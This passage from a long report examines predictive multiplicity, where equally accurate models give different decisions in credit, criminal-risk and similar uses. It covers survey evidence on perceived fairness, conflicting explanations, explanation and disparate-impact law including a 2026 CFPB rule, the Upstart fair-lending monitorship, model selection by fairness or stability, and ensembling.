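Most caseworkers, then, would probably find it more useful to know how the models split and which side the deployed model took than to read a dissenting model's full argument. Experienced staff may make better use of such an argument than these volunteers did, because they can check it against what they know about similar cases. The deployer should also tell caseworkers what to do when the models split evenly, such as asking for another document or a colleague's opinion.

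### What the public thinks when models disagree

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed people who might one day be affected by such decisions. They first asked 199 people to rate the stakes and the uncertainty of 18 uses of AI. They then picked eight of those uses for the main survey of 358 adults in the United States.

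Four of the eight scenarios had high stakes: access to a preventive care plan, job probation, tumour detection and tax audits. The other four had lower stakes: airline seat upgrades, rebooking passengers from a full flight, early access to a shopping app and the removal of fake reviews. Each participant saw one scenario, so about 45 people judged each.

The survey began with a short lesson on how two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, followed by a question to check that participants had understood. They then read about an AI system that agreed with human experts most of the time, and rated four statements on a seven-point scale:

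- the AI will make good decisions;
- the AI will make fair decisions;
- it is appropriate for the organisation to use AI here;
- I would feel comfortable if the organisation used AI to make a decision about me.

Next, participants learned that a second model agreed with the experts just as often but agreed less often with the first model. They rated the same statements again without seeing their earlier answers.

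Their overall ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.703). Ratings of the two statements about decisions fell by an average of 0.122 points, while ratings of the two about using AI rose by 0.131, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The difference between the two pairs was statistically significant, but Meyer and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Both changes were also small compared with the difference between high-stakes and low-stakes scenarios. Before anyone learned about the second model, the average rating was 0.74 points lower in the high-stakes ones.

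Participants had much stronger views about what should happen when the models disagreed. Each chose eight times between two randomly selected remedies, some of which had a small drawback, such as adding $5 to an airline ticket or 15 minutes to the wait to see a doctor. If participants had no preference among the remedies, they would choose each one in half of its pairings.

| When the two models disagree | Share of its pairings that the remedy won |
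|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 79.5% |
| The developer trains a more complex model and uses its output | about 60% |
| The person gets the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| The original model's decision stands | about 42% |
| The person gets the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| The outcome is random | 27.9% |

(The four middle figures are calculated from the differences that Meyer and colleagues report.) Human review was even more popular when the stakes were high. In the scenarios about tumours, care plans and job probation, people did not significantly prefer the option that took no time over one that took 15 minutes of someone's time. Before seeing any list of remedies, participants answered an open question about what the organisation should do. Of the 358 participants, 244 mentioned a human decision and only 10 mentioned chance.

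The scenarios may have favoured human review. In each one, the organisation judged its AI by how often it agreed with human experts, so participants could reasonably expect an expert to give the right answer. In lending or criminal justice, later events can show that the expert was wrong too. None of the eight scenarios covered either field, although loan approval was among the original 18.

### What bystanders can tell us about people who were refused

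The participants were bystanders who knew that the models disagreed about some people, but not that the models disagreed about them, and nobody had refused them anything. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and expect fairness ratings to fall among people who learn that their own outcome depends on the choice of model. A lender therefore can't conclude from the stable ratings that refused applicants would accept such news calmly.

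The survey is better evidence about which remedy an organisation should adopt. Refused applicants have an interest in a rule that resolves every dispute in their favour. The participants had no personal stake and chose human review over that rule, so their preference is not just self-interest. But because the participants had no stake, the survey can't predict how many refused applicants would ask for a review, or how they would feel if the reviewer confirmed the refusal.

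The low score for random outcomes also matters for what an organisation tells people. Participants preferred keeping the original model to a random choice, even though Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically the same for someone who encounters a system once, because that person can't know the outcome in advance either way. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a fixed model may seem more accountable and predictable. People would probably not welcome being told only that a decision was partly arbitrary, without being told who is responsible for it.

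### Contradictory reasons for the same refusal

A refused applicant usually wants to know why. Even when equally accurate models all lead to a refusal, the reasons can differ between models, and sometimes a fact that counts against the applicant in one model counts in the applicant's favour in another.

Suppose a lender has two models that produce a risk score from the applicant's number of credit lines and total debt. Both facts are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.4:

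Model A: risk = 0.5 × credit lines + 0.1 × debt

Model B: risk = −0.2 × credit lines + 0.8 × debt

If people with many credit lines nearly always have a lot of debt, the two models will give almost everyone similar scores, and past cases may not be enough to tell which is better. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both measures scores 0.6 under either model and is refused. The main reason for the refusal is the number of credit lines under Model A but the debt under Model B, where having many credit lines counted in the applicant's favor.

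The models also imply different advice:

| What the applicant does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, refuse | 0.6, refuse |
| Reduces credit lines to the average | 0.1, accept | 0.8, refuse |
| Reduces debt to the average | 0.5, refuse | −0.2, accept |
| Reduces both to the average | 0, accept | 0, accept |

An applicant who follows advice based on Model A and closes some accounts will be worse off if the lender switches to Model B before they reapply.

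Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), measured how often this happens. They formed two sets of models with nearly equal performance for each of three datasets, which covered credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. One set contained 100 neural networks that differed only in their random seed. The other contained the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could also differ in type and settings.

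Brunet and colleagues explained each prediction with Shapley values, a widely used method that estimates how much each fact raised or lowered a person's score. The method compares the model's output with and without the fact, across many combinations of the other facts, and averages the differences. They then compared the explanations for pairs of models on the same 1,000 people in each dataset, using two forms of the method. The table gives the range of results across datasets and forms.

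| Difference between two models' explanations | Models differ only in seed | Models may also differ in type and settings |
|---|---|---|
| The three most important facts, or their directions, differ | 36–72% | 60–84% |
| At least one of the five most important facts changes direction | 0.6–20% | 20–63% |

The models agreed much more often about decisions than about reasons. When half of the applicants were accepted, two models disagreed on the decision for 4% to 13% of people. Agreement about someone's risk did not reliably predict agreement about the reasons, and in two of the three datasets they were almost unrelated. A low conflict ratio therefore shows that a decision is stable, but its explanation may still depend on which model is used.

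The wide ranges show that contradictions are not inevitable. On the insurance data, models that differed only in their random seed almost never disagreed about the direction of an important fact's effect. Brunet and colleagues show mathematically that, for linear models, such reversals become more likely when facts are strongly correlated, as credit lines and debt are in the example. A developer can check for reversals before deployment by comparing the explanations from the stored models.

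The instability also makes it harder to use a disagreeing model's explanation in an appeal. If 96 of a lender's 200 models would have accepted an applicant, there may be many different explanations for those acceptances, and choosing just one to show the applicant would also be arbitrary.

### What the law requires deployers to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

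A lender that decided with Model A must therefore give Model A's reasons. The notice is accurate even though Model B would have counted the credit lines in the applicant's favour. The lender can't substitute Model B's reasons, even if they are easier to explain. It also can't give the most common reasons across all 200 models unless it used those models to make the decision.

These provisions concern why the lender refused the applicant, and they don't require it to mention competing models. Predictive multiplicity raises the question of why the lender uses this model and not another, which the lender doesn't have to explain in the standard notice.

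The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. It also suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That explanation would be the opposite for Model A and Model B, and the company would have to give the one for the model it used.

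Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people to get an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, significantly affects them. The right applies even when a human helps make the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's main rules for these uses do not apply yet.

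Article 86 doesn't mention competing models either. If a loan officer saw that the models were almost evenly split and took this into account, the split was arguably part of the system's role in the decision, and the explanation should include it. The argument is much weaker if the deployer never compared the models. A deployer might therefore avoid the comparison to have less to explain, which is a reason for regulators to ask for it directly.

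### Whether to notify individuals

The main argument for telling people about disagreement is that they can't discover it themselves. Someone whose application is refused, and who is given only the usual reasons, may assume that any competent model would have refused it, and so may not appeal. A notice of the disagreement would help the people with the strongest grounds for a review recognise that they have them.

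Notifying everyone for whom even one model makes a different prediction would be excessive. With the credit model in the sample report, the bank would have to notify at least 280 of its 2,000 applicants a month. For many of them, only a few models would differ, and a notice might give them hope that the evidence doesn't support. The models would split nearly evenly on only about 60 applicants. If the bank refused half of those and notified only the people it refused, it would send about 30 notices a month.

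Even these 30 could misread the percentage. Equally accurate models can split evenly over trivial differences in score around the cut-off, so if 48% of them would have accepted an application, that doesn't mean the applicant had a 48% chance of repaying the loan, or that there is a 48% chance the bank made a mistake. The bank could instead write that "about half" of the models it tested would have accepted the application, and add a sentence on what this doesn't mean.

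The evidence on trust is mixed. Learning about a second model lowered trust in the AI's suggestions in the experiment by Reingold and colleagues, but hardly changed overall fairness ratings in the survey by Meyer and colleagues. Neither study involved people the system had refused. Some loss of trust would be justified, because applicants trust the model too much if they believe a refusal was clear-cut when equally accurate models were evenly split on it.

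The most serious objection to notifying people is that it raises their hopes. If a bank tells people that their refusal depended on its choice of model but offers no remedy, it leaves them with a grievance. The notice could still be useful to someone who can apply to another lender with a different model. It would be of little use where every lender uses the same model, or where a court or tax authority makes the decision. In those cases, the organisation should arrange a remedy before it starts sending notices. The survey suggests that human review would be the most widely accepted remedy.

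A notice that met these objections might read: "We refused your application mainly because of the number of credit lines you have. About half of the equally accurate models we tested would have accepted it. This does not mean you have a 50% chance of repaying the loan. You can ask a loan officer to review your application by 30 January." The first sentence gives the deployed model's actual reason, as US law requires, and the last gives the applicant a way to request a review.

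If the bank also offers advice, it should first test that advice on the stored models. In the example with two models, closing accounts leads to acceptance under one and paying off debt leads to acceptance under the other, so an applicant who does both would be accepted under either. Advice that leads to acceptance under nearly all the competing models is more likely to remain valid when the bank updates its system. Following it may also take more from the applicant, so the bank should explain what the current model requires and how long it expects to use it.

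A bank could test the notice before adopting it for everyone. It could offer the same review to all refused applicants whose cases are evenly disputed, tell a random half of them about the disagreement, and compare how many in each group request a review, how many succeed, and how well they understand the decision. Unlike a survey of bystanders, this trial would provide evidence about people who were actually refused.

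## Choosing one model by a further criterion

A bank that has reported the disagreement between its 200 equally accurate models still has to run one system. If it deploys the model with the lowest measured error, as the bank in the sample report does, a difference of a few test cases may determine which applicants it refuses. It could instead choose the competing model that does best by a further criterion, such as fairness or simplicity.

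### The case for reporting and the case for choosing

Marx and colleagues would report the disagreement and resolve it case by case, giving the people affected a say. They assume that conflicting predictions can't be reconciled, because the bank can't both accept and refuse a disputed applicant.

A developer can justify choosing between equally accurate models by a second goal if it actually has that goal, but not if it adopts the goal only to make the disagreement go away. For example, a hospital that has always wanted a model its doctors can check by hand has a good reason to pick the simplest one. The choice is not justified when a lender tries fairness, simplicity and stability in turn until one of them leads to the model it already preferred.

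Black and colleagues argue that developers could once defend a model as the most accurate one because they assumed there was only one such model. When many models are equally accurate, a developer who looks only at accuracy leaves every other property to chance, and is unlikely to end up with the fairest or most robust candidate. Black and colleagues therefore want the developer to choose deliberately among these models. Doing so need not reduce accuracy, and it gives the bank a reason it can state for using this model and not another.

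Black and colleagues also cite evidence that arbitrary choices between models already affect people. In a study of 500,000 credit files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The bureaus presumably had similar information and the same aim, so Black and colleagues attribute much of the difference to predictive multiplicity.

A defender of case-by-case resolution could reply that a criterion justifies the choice of model but not the individual refusal. Suppose the bank picks the model with the smallest gap in approval rates between men and women, and this model refuses a man whom 110 of the 200 models would accept. The bank's reason concerns groups, and another model with the same small gap might accept him. Black and colleagues concede that, in theory, for any given person some equally accurate model would reverse the prediction,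 and they expect several models to satisfy whatever criteria the developer sets.

The best argument for choosing by a further criterion is that nobody can avoid choosing. A bank that only reports the disagreement between its models still has to deploy something, and picking the model with the lowest error on the selection cases also follows a rule, though few people have had to defend it. If the legal scholar Kim is right that nobody is entitled to a particular model, then an applicant whom the chosen model refuses has also lost nothing he was entitled to.

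Both sides want the developer to state reasons and let others challenge them. A lender with 2,000 applicants a month can't negotiate over each one, so it needs a rule.

### Steps in a deliberate choice

Black and colleagues call the developer's list of requirements a meta-rule. Their example for a loan model requires more than 95% accuracy, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. A developer can put such a rule into practice in five steps:

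1. Fix the accuracy tolerance before looking at the other criterion.
2. State the criterion as an outcome that someone can measure, and say how large a difference matters.
3. Search for models that do well on it.
4. Test the winner on fresh data.
5. Record the choice, the reasons for it, and the limits of time and money on the search.

Written as a formula, the first three steps are to

minimise D(h), subject to R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε,

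where D(h) might be the gap in approval rates between two groups, or the number of features the model uses. Fixing ε first matters because a developer who sees the values of D could widen the tolerance until a favourite qualifies.

Step 2 requires an outcome because changing a model's inputs often doesn't have the effect people expect. Removing nonviolent arrests from a risk score may not change the racial gap, since other features contain much of the same information. Black and colleagues point out that two models can even make identical predictions from completely different features. A developer could exploit this by keeping a troubling pattern of refusals and swapping in features that look harmless.

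The search in step 3 can add little cost, because developers can measure the criterion on each of the versions they already train.

Step 4 guards against choosing a model that only looks fairer by chance. Suppose all 200 models have a true gap of 8 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and each gap is measured with a standard error of one point. If the measurement errors are independent, the lowest of the 200 measured gaps will be about 5.3 points on average. A developer who picks that model will report an improvement that doesn't exist, and the gap will return to 8 points on new applicants. In practice the developer measures every model on the same people, so the errors are partly shared and the false improvement is smaller, but it's still large enough that the chosen model must be tested on cases that weren't used to fit or choose it. *From Decisions to Multiplicity* (Ganesh,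 2026), a summary of doctoral research, reports that chance events in training change a model's measured fairness, and that the order of the training cases has the dominant effect.

### Fairness, simplicity, robustness and stability

A developer who wants a fair model first has to specify whether to close the gap between groups in approval rates, in accuracy or in particular kinds of error. Black and colleagues cite work that reduced such gaps in criminal justice, housing and education without losing accuracy. The hiring company HireVue requires its models to give similar distributions of predictions across groups, and claims that this has little effect on accuracy.

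In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested fairness and simplicity together in a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison for a new crime. They used records of about 17,500 releases to fit scoring systems with small whole-number weights, which staff can add up by hand. They also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise an inmate's score.

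The simple scoring systems were almost as accurate as CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. On 1,881 people released in 2019, the scoring systems had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people who reoffended and its accuracy on people who didn't.

The fairness result is harder to interpret. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one percentage point of the best for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On the training data, the scoring systems fitted without this criterion had a 30-point gap in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend). On the 2019 releases, the same systems had gaps of only 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 points in false negatives. The fairness search reduced the largest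 gap on those releases to about 5 points. Most of the gap seen in the training data was therefore absent on new cases even without selecting for fairness. One possible cause is that the training records for 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the rest. A developer who reported only the improvement on the training data would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of the fairness search.

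A simple model is easier to audit and explain, but models from a simple class can still disagree. For example, the COMPAS models with 44% ambiguity were linear classifiers with 18 features. Applicants may find a model more useful if it relies on things they can change. Black and colleagues suggest choosing such a model, whereas most research looks for the most helpful explanation of a model the developer has already chosen.

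A model is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Ordinary test data can't show this, because they come from the same conditions as the training data. Suppose two models are both wrong about 18% of patients at the hospital that supplied the records. At two other hospitals, the first is wrong about 19% and 20%, and the second about 18% and 31%. A provider that intends to sell to many hospitals should choose the first. A test like this covers only the kinds of change it includes, so a model that works well across hospitals may still fail when doctors adopt a new treatment.

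A model is stable if retraining it would not change its predictions. To find the most stable candidate, a developer can calculate the average share of people on whom each candidate disagrees with the others, and deploy the one with the lowest share. This model is the most typical of the candidates, so an applicant it refuses is less likely to have been refused because of one model's unusual predictions. But it also makes the mistakes that are common among the candidates. Averaging several models usually gives more stable predictions than picking one.

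### Less discriminatory alternatives

In the United States, one further criterion has had legal force. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that treats everyone by the same rule can still be unlawful because of its effects. A case has three steps:

1. The person who sues shows that the practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
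3. The person who sues can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, which serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants. A second model with the same error rate approves 58% and 52%. The second may qualify as a less discriminatory alternative, and predictive multiplicity suggests that such models are often available.

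In the third step of a disparate-impact case, the person suing has to find a less discriminatory model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the firm should search for one before deployment. A firm can hardly call its model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The firm also has the data already and routinely builds alternative models during development, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the means.

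There is some precedent for requiring employers to show that no acceptable alternative exists. Several lower courts did so after the Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. A 1975 decision described the third step, and in 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law and made the employee responsible for showing that an alternative exists. Since then, courts have occasionally considered alternatives at the second step.

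Black, Koepke and colleagues would require a firm to collect or infer the demographic data it needs, test for disparities, search for alternatives, and decide in advance when it will adopt one. It should also document why it stopped searching. How much it should spend depends on its resources, what its competitors do, and the size of the disparity.

Choosing among equally accurate models by a further criterion may bring only a small improvement if the baseline makes few errors, because a replacement can then change few predictions. If the baseline errs on 2% of cases, for example, an equally accurate replacement can change at most 4% of predictions. With two groups of equal size, those changes can narrow a gap in approval rates by at most 8 percentage points, so a 12-point gap could not close.

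Another objection is that choosing a model with race in mind is itself discrimination, especially since the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions. Black, Koepke and colleagues reply that the ruling rests on a constitutional clause that doesn't apply directly to private firms. They add that a developer who compares finished models isn't deciding anyone's case by race. They accept that training a model to equalise approval rates might raise legal concerns, so it matters how a developer finds a model as well as which one it finds.

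### Proving that an alternative exists

By the time a case reaches court, the lender can measure approval rates on new applicants, but it learns about repayment only from those it accepted. A court might therefore measure accuracy on the lender's old data and disparity on the new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a rule no lender could use can pass this test. A rule that accepts exactly the people who repaid in the old data, plus every new applicant, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new applicants.

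Barring that trick alone would not solve the problem, because many ordinary models also fit existing data perfectly but fail on new cases. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition will work. A court has to judge whether the proposed model can reasonably be expected to perform well on future applicants, and it can consider how complex the model is compared with the original.

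They also prove that finding a model with a lower disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general. A firm might cite this result as an excuse, but they argue that the difficulty is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice. When they generated alternative models at random within the same class, some had smaller disparities on new data, in some cases with no loss of performance.

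The firm still has to decide when to stop retraining. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a rule for this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. As the developer retrains, an algorithm calculates an upper limit, correct with high probability, on how much disparity could still fall with more retraining. Once the limit is too small to matter, the developer can stop and show the calculation to a court. The limit covers only continued retraining, so other changes, such as a new source of data, might still give a better result.

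A regulator could instead test whether an alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test of the hypothesis that none exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each of two groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. This definition is demanding because it excludes a model that keeps its overall accuracy by making more mistakes about one group. If the test fails to reject the hypothesis, the reason may be that the regulator has too little data.

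### The 2026 change in credit law

Much of the legal pressure on lenders has since gone. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule amending Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the old official commentary, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful if "means that are less disparate in their impact" would meet the business need equally well. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the bureau has decided that the Act doesn't permit disparate impact claims, and has removed the contrary language. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, and looks instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

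The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026. It doesn't bind courts to the bureau's reading of the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with it. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would sue and that the litigation could take years.

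Other laws still give some firms a reason to search. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, and American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A mortgage lender therefore faces more legal risk than a company that makes unsecured personal loans in a state without such a law. In employment law, disparate impact is part of the statute, so an agency can't remove it by amending a regulation. The duty to search that Black, Koepke and colleagues proposed is still only a proposal, and in federal credit law it's further from acceptance than when they made it.

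### How Upstart and its monitor disagreed about equal accuracy

A firm that agrees to a search may still dispute what it found. Upstart is an American company whose models assess loan applicants for banks, using information such as their education as well as the usual credit data. The Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, criticised its use of educational data. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

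The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, its threshold for looking for alternatives. It varied the model's settings and combinations of features, and found an alternative with a smaller disparity. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor instead recommended using its search method on future versions. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations but rejected the test for deciding whether an alternative performs as well as the current model.

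The monitor measured the uncertainty in the current model's performance and accepted any alternative whose performance fell within that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, along with its uncertainty. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a lender tests both models on 10,000 past loans. The current model gets 1,800 wrong and the alternative gets 1,860 wrong. They disagree on 300 loans, of which the current model gets 180 right and the alternative 120.

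| | Monitor's method | Upstart's method |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Current model's error rate | Difference between the two error rates |
| Estimate | 18.0% | 0.6 points |
| 95% interval | 17.25% to 18.75% | about 0.3 to 0.9 points |
| Conclusion | The alternative's 18.6% is within the range, so it performs comparably | The interval excludes zero, so the alternative is less accurate |

Upstart's interval is narrower because both models were tested on the same 10,000 loans. An unusually difficult batch would raise both error rates, and comparing them cancels out the shared increase.

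Upstart's method is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than the other, but the monitor was asking whether the loss was large enough to matter. The monitor argued that a model optimised for one measure will nearly always score slightly better on it than the alternatives, so a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely adopt any of them, however elaborate its testing. Upstart replied that its business depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Neither persuaded the other, and the monitor acknowledged that a court could side with either.

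The monitor's range narrows as the data grow, like any tolerance taken from a confidence interval, so it is an imperfect measure of practical importance. With a million past loans instead of 10,000, it would exclude the same alternative even though the cost per loan would not change.

A better guide is how the firm treats similar losses in performance elsewhere. The monitor reports that some lenders keep using a model until its performance drops by a fixed amount, such as 5%, between development and later data. A lender that tolerates such a drop because rebuilding the model would be expensive can't plausibly call the same drop unacceptable when it would benefit Black applicants. The choice of performance measure also matters. Upstart's model predicts both early repayment and default, and the monitor found an alternative that was essentially indistinguishable from the current model at predicting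 default alone.

Upstart says its own method of finding alternative models could substantially reduce disparities in approval. The monitor, Relman Colfax, did not check this claim. In its earlier report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), it had warned that a court might accept only alternatives that matched or beat the current model on Upstart's chosen measure.

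### The models that remain after a tie-break

A further criterion may rule out some models and still leave more than one. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues took linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best error rate and looked for those with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other ethnic groups. They found 102 models within 1% of the smallest difference.

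Small differences in fairness are often noise, so a developer who insists on the single best value may be choosing by chance. Suppose fairness is measured by the gap in accuracy between two groups of 2,000 people, and two models disagree about 10% of each group. The standard error of the difference between the models' gaps is about √(2 × 0.10/2,000), or one percentage point. If one model's gap is half a point smaller than the other's, the developer has little reason to think it's fairer.

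The four classifiers from the beginning tie in a more awkward way. Suppose the fact x₁ divides the 100 people into two groups of 50. All four models approve 50 percentage points more of one group than of the other, so minimising the gap doesn't narrow the choice. But models A and C favour the people with x₁ = 1, and models B and D favour those with x₁ = 0, so the choice still decides which group benefits.

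Singh and Castillo report a more encouraging result. Their search produced 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. On average, two of these models chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. They also prove a lower limit on average agreement, given the models' error rates. For 78 models that each err on 35% of cases, the limit is about 54%, far below the 91% observed. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

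The requirements for fairness and for rewarding rehabilitation may have reduced disagreement by excluding some conflicting models. Singh and Castillo suggest this but did not test it against a set of models without those requirements. Their search may also have missed conflicts, because they fitted every model to the same training data and varied the solver's random seed. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that keeping the data fixed hides much of the disagreement. The share of people with a conflicting prediction should therefore be read as at least 30%. Even at 30%, the result depended on the model for hundreds of people in the 2019 group.

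### Who chooses

Distinguishing between intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices helps show how much of a model was chosen deliberately. A bank may set its tolerance intentionally, fill in missing incomes with the average by convention, and arbitrarily accept whatever random seed the software supplies. Adding a fairness criterion makes one more choice intentional but leaves the others unchanged.

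Ganesh links each type of choice to a different concern. Intentional choices let a developer steer the model, arbitrary ones make its predictions arbitrary, and conventional ones can make different firms' models alike. If every lender fills in missing incomes in the same way, an applicant with irregular earnings may be refused everywhere, even though no lender intended this. A developer who lists the choices by type before training can consider which conventions to change.

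By default, the developer's technical staff make all these decisions, although their training does not prepare them to judge whether a smaller racial gap is worth more than a model that applicants can understand. Outsiders have sometimes been involved. In Catalonia, researchers at the Justice Department helped Singh and Castillo translate the legal rules on reoffending into labels for the data, but they took no part in modelling decisions. Meyer and colleagues surveyed members of the public on what should happen when models disagree, rather than on which model to use.

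A lender that wanted affected people to take part could show a panel of past applicants and loan officers a few candidates and their consequences, such as these:

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 18.0% | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| Gap in approval rates between men and women | 9 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Facts used about each applicant | 60 | 45 | 8 |
| Predictions that differ from Model P | – | 5% | 6% |

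People can have a view on this table without knowing how to build a model. Some would choose Q for its smaller gap, and others would choose R because an applicant could see what to change. The lender should ask panel members to choose before they learn what each model predicts about them, since most people would otherwise favour the one that accepts them. Members would still know their own age and sex, so a simple vote could let the majority choose a model that suits themselves. In the sample report, applicants under 25 were the group most affected by the choice of model but made up only a tenth of the total, so a panel chosen in proportion to the applicants would give them little influence.

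The panel's preference also needs to carry some authority. In the Upstart case, two outside organisations and an independent monitor spent more than three years on the question, with unusual access to the company's data. Upstart still decided alone how much accuracy it was willing to lose.

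## Combining the models or correcting them until they agree

A lender with 200 equally accurate models can combine them instead of choosing one. It can run all 200 on every application and use their average risk score or the majority's decision, without changing the models. It can also look up what happened to past applicants the models disagreed about and correct the models that were wrong.

### How averages and votes steady predictions

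Averaging many separately trained models partly cancels out the chance effects of each model's training. The table shows the probability that the lender refuses an applicant if it draws its models at random from a much larger set of competing models.

| Share of the larger set that would refuse | One model | Vote of 25 models | Vote of 101 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 54% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% | 98% |
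| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 80% of the larger set would refuse an applicant, a vote gives practically the same answer every time, but if only 51% would, the answer still depends on which models the lender drew, even with 101 of them. Banerjee and colleagues warn that two small groups of models from the same training procedure can contradict each other for this reason. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) also finds that combining models removes much but not all of the instability, and proposes groups of models that sometimes abstain.

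In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) measured instability as the share of retrainings that change a person's prediction. On data about home equity loans, they repeatedly left out random batches of training cases and rebuilt their decision trees. Average instability was 4.1% for a single tree and 0.5% for a vote over the competing trees. Combining trees that were each trained on a random part of the data worked equally well. On artificial data designed to produce many conflicting models, the vote reduced average instability from 27.5% to 8.0%, while combining trees trained on random parts of the data reduced it to 3.3%.

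The 5,497 competing trees from the home equity data made only 347 distinct sets of predictions. To stop the most common set from deciding every vote, Edelhertz and colleagues removed the duplicates, sorted the rest into 50 clusters and gave each cluster one vote. The winning prediction may then differ from the one most of the original trees made, so a lender that votes this way should report that it counted clusters rather than trees.

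Combining models can also make predictions less stable when the training data changes only slightly. In a task that assigned causes of death from interviews with relatives, leaving out one training case changed 0.2% of a single tree's predictions on average, but 1.3% of the predictions of a combination of trees. When Edelhertz and colleagues resampled the whole training set, 12.5% of the combination's predictions changed, compared with 31.7% of the single tree's. Developers should therefore test a combination with changes to the training data as large as those they expect between versions.

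Averaging usually reduces error as well. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, build on a simple identity for two models. It uses the squared error (also called the Brier score), which is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

error of the average = (error of A + error of B) / 2 − D / 4,

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. The more the models differ, the more the average gains over a model picked at random from the two.

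Suppose models A and B score 1,000 past loan applicants and agree about 900 of them. A gives each of the other 100 a 0.70 risk of default, B gives each 0.40, and 45 of them defaulted. Within this group, A's squared error is 0.310 and B's is 0.250. The average of the two scores is 0.55, and its squared error is 0.280 − 0.30²/4 = 0.2575, where 0.280 is the midpoint of the two models' errors and 0.30 is the gap between their scores. That is better than the midpoint but worse than B alone. With a cut-off of 0.50, the average also leads the lender to refuse all 100 people, of whom 55 repaid. Averaging can't reveal these problems because it doesn't use the outcomes.

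Eaton and colleagues also offer a way to judge whether a combination contains enough models. It applies to stacking, in which the developer fits a further model that decides how much weight each prediction gets. If two developers each stack k models independently, the expected squared difference between their final scores is at most

4 × (error with k models − error with 2k models).

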